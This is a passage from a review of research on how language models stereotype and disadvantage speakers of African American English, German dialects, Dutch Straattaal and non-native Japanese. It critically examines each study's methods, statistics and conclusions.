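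To test associations with jobs, the researchers replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models linked AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Across the 65 occupations with a prestige rating from a US survey, the association with AAE explained 19 per cent of the variation in prestige. The researchers report that this trend held for every model, but for GPT-3.5 the association explained only 2 per cent, which is not statistically significant. GPT-4's interface did not allow the analysis. So there is little evidence of a link between AAE and job prestige in the two models trained with human feedback.

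The most widely reported results concern crime. The researchers told a model that someone was accused of an unspecified crime, gave a tweet as the defendant's only statement, and compared the probabilities of *acquitted* and *convicted*. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the choice was between *life* and *death*.

| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
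|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Overall, the conviction rate was 68.7 per cent for AAE and 62.1 per cent for SAE, and the death-sentence rate was 27.7 per cent for AAE and 22.8 per cent for SAE. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for T5.

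To calculate these percentages, the researchers divided each outcome's probability by its probability in the same prompt without a tweet, and counted the outcome with the higher ratio. Suppose a model gives *life* 0.90 and *death* 0.05 without a tweet, and 0.88 and 0.06 with one. Because *death* has risen by a fifth while *life* has fallen, the case counts as a death sentence, although *life* is still far more likely. The method is a sensible way to detect a shift toward one outcome, but it doesn't measure how many defendants a model would sentence to death.

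Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor without human-feedback training. They rated the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the race, the average rating rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. (The journal version gives the first figure as 0.22, but only the preprint's −0.22 fits the reported test statistic.) When the prompt contained dialect, the average did not change significantly (−1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5). Human-feedback training therefore widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, as Hofmann and colleagues write in their abstract, but only because the overt ones improved. The data don't show that it made the covert ones worse.

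### Dialect, mistakes or informality

A model could give these results for reasons other than the prestige of AAE, and Hofmann and colleagues tested several of these reasons on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They measured stereotype strength, the average score of the adjectives that the 1933 students chose for African Americans minus the average score of the other adjectives, with zero meaning no stereotype.

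Spelling cannot be the whole explanation, because sentences such as *she be drinking*, which have no unusual spelling, had a strength of 0.111 when compared with sentences such as *she's usually drinking*. That was the highest of the eight features tested, and more than twice the 0.049 for writing *-in* instead of *-ing*. A made-up mistake that isn't part of African American English, *he am going*, had no effect.

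Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the stereotypes well either. When the researchers randomly changed letters and words in the SAE tweets, the result was much harder for the models to predict than AAE, but the stereotype strength was only 0.048, against 0.097 for the AAE tweets. Larger versions of T5 were better at predicting AAE than smaller ones, yet their stereotypes were stronger, rising from 0.005 in the smallest to 0.113 in the largest. If too little exposure were the cause, the stereotypes should have weakened as the models improved. The paper describes stronger stereotypes in larger models as a general trend, but in GPT-2 the strength hardly changed, from 0.087 in the smallest version to 0.089 in the largest.

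The researchers also compared dialects, using stories converted into each dialect by rule. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, though the Indian English result was not significant. They take this as evidence that the models are not simply prejudiced against all dialects. But the adjectives are stereotypes about African Americans, so a low score for Indian English doesn't rule out that the models associate it with other stereotypes about Indians.

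Informality is harder to rule out as an explanation. The matched tweets are the pairs from Groenwold and colleagues, and Harvey and colleagues pointed out that the AAE half often has more swearing and texting habits. The effect of AAE on the same three models was about three times as strong with these tweets (0.097) as with the converted stories (0.029). The tweets may contain more dialect features per sentence, and more features did produce stronger stereotypes, but some of the difference could come from the swearing. The random-error test doesn't rule this out, because it started from the cleaned-up SAE versions.

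The content of the tweets also affects the verdicts, though not consistently. The gap in death sentences was 3.0 percentage points with matched tweets and 8.5 with unmatched ones, but the gap in convictions was 8.5 points with matched tweets and 2.7 with unmatched ones.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided some of these problems and tested newer models. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 frustrated or confrontational messages in SAE, then made a second version of each by adding nine features of AAE grammar and pronunciation. In early 2026 he asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about them. The gap is the percentage of "yes" answers for AAE minus the percentage for SAE, averaged over the models.

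| Question | Gap in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

This is the best evidence that models released in 2025 still have the bias. The answers on tone are the least informative, because someone who admires AAE might still call it unusual in professional writing. The answers on intelligence have no such innocent explanation, because the two versions say the same thing.

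The test uses only 15 introductions, with no reported check by AAE speakers and no casual SAE version for comparison. Each request also mixed ten texts from both varieties, which let the models compare them and may have widened the gaps.

An informal SAE version would be easy to add to any of these tests. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) indirectly supports the idea that grammar is the main cause, since syntax triggered bias most strongly in all six models it covers. However, that bias is a preference for continuing a text in SAE, which is different from judging the writer negatively.

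### Rating writers side by side

Employers usually compare applicants instead of judging each one alone. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparison makes the bias worse. It used the same 2,019 tweet pairs and had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, laziness and politeness. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini, probably GPT-4o mini. Each model rated every tweet alone and then alongside the other tweet in its pair.

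The researchers report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the SAE and AAE scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets alone, they rated SAE more favorably on nearly every trait, but often only slightly. The effect on articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while the effect on determination was below 0.2. Three quarters of Llama's effects were below 0.5.

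Most gaps grew when the models scored speakers side by side. The change was largest in DeepSeek-V3, where *d* rose by 52 per cent on average. Its *d* had previously been above 0.5 on eight of the twelve traits, but in the side-by-side test every trait except determination showed a large effect. These are some of the average side-by-side scores, with SAE first.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
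|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |

GPT-4.0-mini rated SAE as less coherent, although the paper says that this model gave SAE lower scores on negative traits. Either incoherence is an exception that the paper doesn't mention, or the figures contain an error.

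The title's claim is too general. In an appendix, Kondapally and colleagues repeated the test on two other 8B versions of Llama. The models still favored SAE, but without dialect labels the side-by-side effects were smaller than in Llama-3.1-8B, and comparison did not consistently enlarge the bias. Comparison clearly enlarged it in DeepSeek-V3, but a tester can't assume the same of another model.

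Other differences between the two conditions could have affected the gap. The researchers asked about the content of single tweets, but for side-by-side tweets they asked for scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the model may have switched from rating a message to rating its writer. Llama refused about 40 per cent of the single-tweet requests and only 11 per cent of the paired ones, and the researchers left refusals out, so its two sets of scores cover different tweets. They also don't report randomising which tweet came first. Future tests should keep the question the same, use only tweets the model rated in both conditions, and run every pair in both orders.

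Real applicants rarely say exactly the same thing, and their applications differ in many ways besides dialect. When a model scores two messages with the same content, it has little except dialect to base a difference on. A side-by-side test with matched texts may therefore overstate the effect of dialect on a real shortlist.

Informality is a problem with the tweets too. In one pair in the paper, the AAE version begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "nite nite", while the SAE version has standard spelling and full punctuation. The only clear AAE feature is the missing *is*. The model gave both tweets 3 for intelligence, but gave the AAE version 5 for incoherence and the SAE version 2. The run-on sentence in the AAE version could explain much of that difference.

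### Naming a race and naming a dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave favourable answers when the prompt named a race. Kondapally and colleagues report that telling models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse, "contrary to prior work". The two findings seem to conflict, possibly because safety training teaches models to be careful with the word *Black* but not with the names of dialects.

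These results conflict less than they seem to, because naming the dialect increased the bias mainly when the tweets were presented side by side. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama rated tweets one at a time, they showed less bias with the dialect label than without it. In the labelled side-by-side prompt, the Standard American English tweet always came first, so the order may also have contributed to the increase.

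The two studies also measured different things, since Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet already in AAE. A model that rates the tweet poorly will still do so when the label is added. A cleaner test is to name the dialect without showing it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten models and found that naming a German dialect caused more bias than showing it, so favourable answers about a named race don't carry over to every named group.

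Several results fit the safety-training explanation. The large improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 appeared only with race labels. In Törnberg's study, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 percentage points on average, but rated AAE writers as much less hireable. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two models refused more requests from users who said they were Black but fewer from users who wrote in AAE, which suggests that explicit racial words make the models more cautious.

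Other results don't fit the idea that safety training reduced bias about race but missed the names of dialects. RoBERTa and T5 had no human-feedback training, but they also linked *Black* with mostly favourable adjectives such as *passionate* and *artistic*. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had already filtered much of the open racism out of the training text, so filtering could explain part of the difference. The protection against racial bias is also incomplete. Törnberg found that 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. If safety training had simply missed dialect names, it is also unclear why a label reduced the bias in two of the three models when they rated tweets alone.

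Another explanation, unrelated to safety training, is that naming a dialect draws attention to language, and several of the traits in Kondapally and colleagues' list, such as articulation and incoherence, are about language. Some labels also imply a ranking, such as "standard German" against "Alemannic German dialect". A model could respond to the words *standard* and *dialect* without any opinion about the people.

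The safety-training explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it directly. A direct test would show the same model the same tweets with no label, with the writer's race, with the name of the dialect, and with both, and then the labels alone. The model should judge the writers on traits that aren't about language, such as laziness and honesty. The test should also include a version of the model from before preference tuning. If safety training is responsible, the race label and the dialect label should have similar effects in the earlier version and different effects in the later one.

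### Whether trait scores predict decisions

People worry about trait scores because a model that links AAE with laziness might turn down AAE speakers for jobs. Hofmann and colleagues found that, on average, models linked AAE with negative traits and made harsher decisions about its speakers, but the two results didn't match well within individual models. The base version of RoBERTa had one of the stronger stereotypes (0.118), yet it sentenced AAE speakers to death less often than SAE speakers (24.6 against 28.8 per cent). The medium version of GPT-2 linked AAE with *dirty* and *stupid*, but its death-sentence rates for the two groups were nearly equal, at 5.5 and 5.3 per cent.

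Eleven model versions have published figures for both stereotype strength and death sentences. The rank correlation between stereotype strength and the gap in death sentences is about 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few models. For convictions, the correlation is 0.5 across seven versions. Trait scores may still be a useful warning, but a tester interested in a particular decision has to test that decision.

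A model can show opposite biases in association and decision tests. Bui et al. found that models linked German dialect writers with unfriendly adjectives but treated them as friendlier when choosing between colleagues.

The decisions in these studies are also far from real ones, since an employer hiring a psychologist would see more than one tweet. A bias that decides the outcome when there is no other evidence may have little effect when the model also sees a full CV. But the bias could matter more than the averages suggest if a company interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants and small differences in score determine who gets an interview.

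A company that plans to use a model for hiring should therefore run the test on its own task. It could take real applications with the applicants' consent, have AAE speakers write a second version of each cover letter, and add a casual SAE version. It should then run every version through its actual screening prompt, with the CV attached, and count how often an applicant's place on the shortlist changes with the dialect. Because this test uses the model's answers, it also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

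## Comparing the model's ranking with people's attitudes

A model that rates writers of AAE as less intelligent may have learned the attitudes of American society. To support that claim, a tester needs to know how people rate the same writers. Hofmann and colleagues had no such ratings. A few researchers have since put the same questions to people and models, and found that models reproduce some attitudes closely but not others.

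### Separate scores for status and solidarity

People judge speakers mainly on two dimensions, status (traits such as intelligent, competent and educated) and solidarity (traits such as friendly, trustworthy and considerate). Speakers of nonstandard varieties generally get lower ratings on both, especially on status. In one large German survey, however, people thought speakers of Saxon were less educated but friendlier than speakers of standard German.

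A single overall score hides differences between traits. Suppose people rate dialect writers 20 points lower than standard writers on education and 10 points higher on friendliness, while a model rates them 20 points lower on education and 10 points lower on friendliness. The model matches people on education but reverses their view on friendliness. The average gap is −5 for people and −15 for the model, which makes the model seem only to exaggerate a mild dislike.

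For each trait, the tester should check whether the model's gap is in the same direction as people's and how the two gaps compare in size. The tester can also check whether the traits with the largest gaps among people have the largest gaps in the model.

### Comparing gaps instead of ratings

A high correlation between a model's ratings and people's is weaker evidence than it looks that the model shares their attitudes. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) compared ratings from 217 people born in the UK with ratings from 12 models. Both groups rated 70 pairs of tweets for formality and for the writer's carefulness and age. The tweets in each pair differed in the spelling of one word, such as *doing* and *doin*. GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.845. But a dummy rater based only on whether the spelling was standard, which gave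 0 or 1 to every respelled tweet and 99 or 100 to every other tweet, reached 0.717.

The better method is to subtract one rating in each pair from the other and correlate these gaps. The dummy's correlation then falls to −0.059, GPT-5's to 0.524 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 0.414. These two models therefore partly predict which respellings matter most to people. A perfect score is unrealistic because people disagree about the gaps too. One person's gaps correlated with the average of everyone else's at only 0.25 to 0.42, depending on the trait.

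Correlations also don't measure whether the model's ratings shift as much as people's. When a tweet had *doin* or a similar form, people rated its writer 41 points less careful on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 rated the writer 53 points less careful. Formality ratings dropped by 47 points for people and 42 for GPT-5. Compared with people, GPT-5 overstated the carelessness of all seven kinds of respelling in the experiment and understated the informality of six.

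It is risky to compare people and models by Cohen's *d* or any other measure that divides the gap by the spread of the ratings. GPT-5's repeated formality ratings of a tweet had an average standard deviation of 6.7, compared with 17.4 for ratings by different people. Dividing the formality gaps for *doin* by these figures gives 6.3 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for people, even though GPT-5's gap is smaller in points. Comparing gaps in points on a shared scale is fairer.

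The model and the people should also be tested under the same conditions. The people in this experiment saw both versions of a tweet together, and all 12 models' responses matched theirs more closely when the models were also given both versions together.

### Are German dialect speakers friendly?

Bui and colleagues chose six traits that earlier research had linked to German dialect speakers: friendly, uneducated, rural, temperamental, careless and closed-minded. They collected 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven varieties: Low German, North Frisian, Saterfrisian, Ripuarian (which includes the dialect of Cologne), Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

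In the association task, each of ten models saw a dialect text by one writer and its standard version by another, and assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Half of the adjectives fitted the dialect stereotype and half meant the opposite. The bias score is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean the opposite) − 1

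If the dialect writer gets four adjectives such as *illiterate* and one such as *scholarly*, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The maximum is 1, 0 means no bias, and a negative score means the model reverses the stereotype.

GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for *uneducated*, and the larger Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.99 for *careless*. Misspelling alone doesn't explain these scores. When the researchers added random errors to about half the words of the standard texts, every model showed less bias against those texts than against dialect on every trait except friendliness.

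Friendliness is the only clearly positive trait of the six that people associate with dialect speakers, and many of the models associated them with unfriendliness instead. Bui and colleagues tested each model twice, once with dialect texts and once with only the name of the dialect, for 20 tests in total. In nine tests the model gave the dialect writer the unfriendly adjectives, in five it agreed with people and gave the friendly ones, and in six it showed no significant bias.

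The results differed in the decision task, where the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a choice, such as which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for education, meaning that over 95 per cent of its choices fitted the stereotype. The models now agreed with people on friendliness, favouring the dialect writers. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's press statement, *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), mentions the reversal but not these decisions.

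One possible explanation is that the adjective test picks up a general dislike of dialect. A model that assigns every bad trait to the dialect writer will seem to match people's attitudes on the negative traits and reverse them on friendliness. The decisions could be less sensitive to this dislike because their options are milder. In one, the model chose which writer should help a "chatty" new colleague settle in and which should help a "distant" one. But matching a writer with the chatty colleague is weak evidence that the model associates that writer with warmth. A better test would include several traits on which people prefer dialect speakers.

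The German results don't show whether models exaggerate people's attitudes. The researchers compared the models' scores with general survey findings, not with people's ratings of the same texts, and a model forced to choose between two writers can score near 1 even if its preference is slight. The surveys also don't closely match the seven varieties tested. The one the researchers rely on for friendliness covered Bavarian and Saxon, and the dialect people thought less educated was Saxon, which is not among the seven. The models treated all seven much alike. To find out whether Germans do too, a tester could start with the representative survey data in Plewnia's *Measuring attitudes towards standard German and German dialects*.

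Overall, the models copy the direction of the negative German stereotypes. They often reverse the positive stereotype when choosing adjectives, but not when making decisions.

### Sizes of the gaps in Dutch

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a like-for-like comparison. Straattaal ("street language") developed among young people in Dutch cities and mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families. In Straattaal, *doekoe* means money. Dutch people often associate Straattaal with young, working-class men from migrant families.

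The researchers asked 83 native Dutch speakers and seven models to rate Straattaal and Standard Dutch on six 100-point scales. The figures below are the differences between the two ratings. A positive number means the rater linked Straattaal more strongly with the description on the left.

| Description | People | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background | 45 | 50 | 50 | −18 |
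| Low social class | 36 | 46 | 45 | −10 |
| Young | 42 | 23 | 22 | −16 |
| Male | 25 | 23 | 9 | −10 |
| From the urban west | 29 | 13 | 7 | 22 |
| Negative overall | 44 | 6 | 10 | −10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 associate Straattaal with a migration background about as strongly as people do. They associate it with low social class more strongly than people do, as do all the other models except Qwen3-30B. They associate it less strongly with youth, and their output seems to reflect little of people's low opinion of it.

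The last row partly reflects how the researchers averaged the models' answers. Each model answered with no role, in the role of someone who uses Straattaal and in the role of someone who doesn't, and the table combines all three. In the role of a Straattaal user, every model preferred Straattaal to Standard Dutch, which lowers the average. The differences that Oldenhof and colleagues report between the roles imply an average gap of about 25 points across the seven models with no role, still well below the 44 points for people. The gap may be larger among the Dutch public, because the researchers deliberately recruited Straattaal users, who rated it more favourably.

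The models also differed from people when asked to answer as users or non-users of Straattaal. Their overall opinion of Straattaal compared with Standard Dutch differed by 68 points between the two roles, while actual users and non-users differed by 21 points. People who used Straattaal also linked it with migration about as strongly as everyone else did, but models answering as users linked it less strongly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group is therefore a poor substitute for asking the group, at least for this variety.

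The best models thus reproduce Dutch people's association of Straattaal with migration, exaggerate its association with class, and understate their dislike of it. The scales include no separate question about warmth, so the results can't show whether the weaker dislike concerns status, solidarity or both.

### Sizes of the gaps in Japanese

Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, measured status and solidarity separately. They used emails written by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a recommendation letter, and native speakers' rewrites of them. Each of 1,536 native speakers read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on nine traits, three each for status, solidarity and fluency. Six models rated 145 pairs of these emails. Neither the people nor the models received any information about the writers.

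All six models gave learners lower scores than native writers on all three dimensions, as people did. The table shows the learners' average score minus the native writers'.

| Dimension | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (fluent, clear, precise) | −1.11 | −0.95 |
| Status (intelligent, competent, educated) | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate) | −0.49 | about −0.22 |

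The solidarity figure for GPT-5.4 follows from the reported difference between its status and solidarity gaps. Its status gap roughly matches people's, since a difference of 0.05 is too small to call an exaggeration. Most of the other gaps were smaller than people's, including every model's solidarity gap. PLaMo Prime 2.1, a Japanese commercial model, came closest to people on solidarity, with a gap of −0.38. The two small open models had the smallest gaps overall.

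A rater can reasonably find a learner's email less fluent. The lower status scores may follow from that, because people tend to think less of a writer whose text takes effort to read. This is the human counterpart of the exposure explanation, and it doesn't assume any prejudice against foreigners. The lower solidarity scores are harder to explain this way, since a grammatical mistake is weak evidence of whether someone is considerate. Orita and colleagues suggest that people mark learners down on solidarity because they recognise them as outsiders, while models respond mainly to the text. That would explain the models' smaller gaps, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The native speakers may also have made the emails more polite when they rewrote them.

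As further support, the researchers report that the models' scores differed significantly between learners whose first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish in 17 of 18 tests, while people's scores did not. This contrast is not clear-cut, because people's ratings vary a lot and each email had only four or five raters, so a real difference between the groups could easily go undetected. The lowest *p*-value for people's scores was 0.055, just short of significance. The researchers should have tested whether the differences between groups were larger in the models' scores than in people's.

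The models also generated short explanations of their ratings. At most 11 per cent of these mentioned competence, although the models consistently rated learners lower on it. A company that checks a model's stated reasons for bias could therefore miss the status gap. The researchers counted keywords automatically and didn't check the counts by hand, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

In this experiment, the models reproduce the direction of people's attitudes but mostly in a weaker form, especially on solidarity. A smaller gap can still do harm, because a model that screens thousands of applications applies its gap to all of them, whereas human recruiters differ and some may have no gap at all.

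### Named varieties and indirect tests

Naming a variety has more effect on models than on people. In the German study's decision task, naming the dialect and showing it produced significantly different levels of bias in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced the larger bias in 88 per cent of those. In the association task, the difference was significant in 44 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced the larger bias in 70 per cent of those.

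Oldenhof and colleagues found a similar effect in Dutch and compared the models with people. They asked the models to match each of a set of Straattaal and Standard Dutch words with one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. The bias score again runs from −1 to 1. Telling the models which words were Straattaal and which names suggested a migration background raised their scores by 0.36 on average. When 40 people did a version of the test, giving them this information made no difference. They scored 0.84 on average and in most cases matched every word with the stereotypical name, so they had probably recognised the two categories without being told.

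Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 on this test and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, both close to people's scores, while Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. The newer and larger commercial models had the strongest associations, but size does not reliably predict the score, since the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 0.48 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.41. The German results show a more consistent pattern with size. When the decision task used dialect texts, the larger model of a family was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference.

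These results count against the idea that a model is biased against a variety because it has had too little exposure to that variety. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that models with more exposure to Straattaal have also had more exposure to what people say about its speakers. When they counted only the Straattaal words that a model could define correctly, the bias fell by just 0.08.

Researchers often describe word-matching tests such as the German association task as measures of "implicit" bias. In psychology, an implicit attitude is an automatic reaction that a person may not endorse. It is usually measured with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words with two keys. If they are faster when Straattaal words share a key with migrant names than when they share one with native Dutch names, they associate Straattaal with migrant names. The Dutch participants showed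 a strong association, with a mean score of 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, but these scores barely correlated with their slider ratings of migration background (0.19).

The models' word-matching scores and slider ratings correlated at 0.58 even without labels. Oldenhof and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tests draw on the same learned associations in different ways. People who did the word-matching test also seemed to follow a deliberate strategy. It is safer to call this test indirect, because it doesn't show that a model has a hidden attitude separate from the one it states.

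### Languages without a human comparison

No 2025 or 2026 study seems to have had people and models judge the same speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Indian or Spanish varieties.

In the closest study, *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared the prestigious Arabic of Cairo with Sa'idi, a southern variety that Egyptians stereotype as rural and uneducated. They took Sa'idi sentences and made one version with a feature, usually just one, changed to its Cairene form, and another with a nonsense form instead. Four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80 per cent of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was still Sa'idi. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did so about half the time. When the models ranked the Cairene version first, they still ranked the Sa'idi version above the nonsense one in about 90 per cent of cases,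 so they didn't treat Sa'idi as gibberish.

This ranking matches the social one, but a model can assign a sentence a low probability without rating its writer lower. Sa'idi is also much rarer online than Cairene, so either exposure or prestige could explain the result.

In Chinese, *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) separates warmth from competence. In one set of ratings, people from Shanghai get 5.00 for intelligence and 2.10 for friendliness, while people from Heilongjiang in the north-east get 3.00 and 4.11. Surveys of attitudes to dialects often find the same trade-off between status and solidarity. However, the prompts name regions and contain no dialect, so the ratings may have nothing to do with language. *RegioZH* (2026) does cover Chinese varieties, but it only tests how well models understand them.

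The Indian work has a similar gap. *FairI Tales* (2025) examines stereotypes about named regional groups, and *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) tests whether Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English changes the restaurants and products that a model recommends. For Spanish, *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tests ten models on regional vocabulary, and *It's the same but not the same* (2025) finds that models recognise the Spanish of Spain best. Neither Spanish paper measures how models rate the speakers.

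Filling the gap would not be expensive. Eida and colleagues already have 134 sets of matched sentences. A tester could ask a few hundred Egyptians and several models to rate the writers of these sentences on the nine traits from the Japanese study. The raters should include people from both Cairo and the south, because the two groups may well disagree about who sounds friendly.

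## Testing the quality and the variety of answers

People usually ask chatbots for help with homework, code or a difficult email, and few ask one to rate their intelligence. A model's ranking of varieties therefore affects them mainly through the answers they get. A tester can ask the same question in two varieties, compare how good the answers are, and check which variety the model replies in.

### The same problem in AAE and SAE

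Accuracy is the easiest aspect of quality to test because testers can use problems with known answers. Elle reran ReDial on newer models. ReDial contains 1,200 reasoning problems in programming, logic, arithmetic and planning, which AAE speakers had rewritten from SAE. Each model answered both versions of every problem, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with step-by-step reasoning, averaged over the four kinds of problem.

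| Model | SAE | AAE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | −4.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | −4.2 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | −5.7 |

Every model did worse on AAE, with or without reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 8.9 per cent of the SAE problems wrong and 12.0 per cent of the AAE ones, a gap of about three points, so someone writing in AAE would see about a third more mistakes. Llama 8B has the largest gap in points but made only 13 per cent more mistakes in AAE, because it made so many in SAE. Testers should report both the gap in points and the relative increase in mistakes, since the gap in points tends to shrink as models approach full marks.

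Step-by-step reasoning made the models much more accurate, but it didn't reliably close the gap between SAE and AAE. It reduced GPT-5.5's gap from 3.7 points to 3.1 and increased Llama 70B's from 2.9 to 4.4. Without reasoning, six of the eight models solved fewer than 3 per cent of the planning problems in either variety. This partly hides the gaps, because a model that can't solve a problem in SAE can't do worse on it in AAE.

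To check whether the gaps could be due to chance, Elle used McNemar's test, which suits matched texts because it counts only the problems that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. Suppose a model gets 80 problems right only in SAE and 43 right only in AAE. The net loss is 37 problems out of 1,200, or 3.1 points. The test squares the difference and divides by the sum of the two counts, giving 37²/123 = 11.1, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. If the model were more erratic, with counts of 400 and 363, the net loss would still be 3.1 points, but the test would give only 1.8, which is not significant.

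Even a significant gap might not come from the dialect itself. Models may have seen the SAE problems during training, because they come from public benchmarks such as GSM8K for arithmetic, whereas the AAE versions are newer and less widely copied. Elle also had a model correct the grammar of some of the original arithmetic questions, which would add to the gap if the AAE versions kept mistakes that the SAE versions lost. Rewriting the problems in AAE could also have made some of them harder to follow. A tester could check this by giving both versions to AAE speakers and seeing whether they also make more mistakes on the AAE ones.

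### AAE compared with misspellings and translations

If models did worse on AAE only because it looks unusual, misspelt SAE should cause similar losses. Elle ran this comparison on ReDial and also tested versions with random capitals and machine translations into six languages. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points on average, while the misspelt and translated versions lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

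These averages cover nine small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They do not include GPT-5.5, although its gap with step-by-step reasoning also happens to be 3.09 points. So there is no evidence yet that GPT-5.5 handles misspelt SAE better than AAE.

For the small models, the comparison counts strongly against the spelling explanation. It also counts against the simplest form of the exposure explanation, in which accuracy falls as text becomes less familiar. Elle measured how unexpected each text was to the models by its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the words badly. Compared with the intact SAE problems, perplexity was typically 65 per cent higher for the AAE problems and 106 per cent higher for SAE problems with 15 per cent of the letters missing. The models therefore predicted the damaged SAE less well than the AAE,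 but still solved more of the damaged problems.

Exposure could still matter, because typing errors occur in all kinds of text and give a model plenty of practice working out the intended word, but it may rarely see AAE grammar in a logic puzzle. The AAE writers could also change the sentence structure, which random errors leave intact. The comparison therefore doesn't show that prestige causes the loss. A better control would be a version of each problem in casual SAE, with the sentences restructured as much as in the AAE version.

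The translations also provide a recent comparison of whole languages, from French and Chinese, which have plenty of training text, through Hindi and Polish, which have less, to Khmer and Yoruba, which have little. A loss of at most 1.23 points is surprisingly small for such a range, especially in models of this size. But it may understate the gap between the answers that Yoruba and English speakers get. Google Translate produced the texts, which are probably closer to the English originals than a question a Yoruba speaker would write. Many of the answers are also numbers or code, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model can explain anything in Yoruba.

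### How speakers rated ChatGPT's replies

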